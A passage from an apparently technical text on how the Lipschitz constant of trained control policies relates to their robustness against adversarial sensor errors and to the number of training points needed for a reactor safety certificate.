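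Given these results, it is reasonable to prefer a small Lipschitz bound when choosing among policies trained for the same task. The results do not show how far the pendulum could fall under the worst allowed error. Barbara and colleagues searched for harmful errors by gradient descent, in four windows of 50 samples each, and a stronger or longer search might find a more harmful sequence.

The correlation also depends on each policy having been trained on the plant it was later tested on. Such training tends to discard policies that react in the wrong direction, such as u = 0.2y on the draining tank. Among the policies that remain, a flatter one may well be more robust. The same bound would not support that expectation for an untrained policy or one moved to another plant.

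When the proof includes the plant, a small Lipschitz constant reduces the number of training points needed. Alsmeier and colleagues limited their network's constant to 3.5 during training. With a constant of 10 and everything else unchanged, the training points would need to be about twice as close together, and the reactor certificate would require about 98 million of them instead of 6.4 million.
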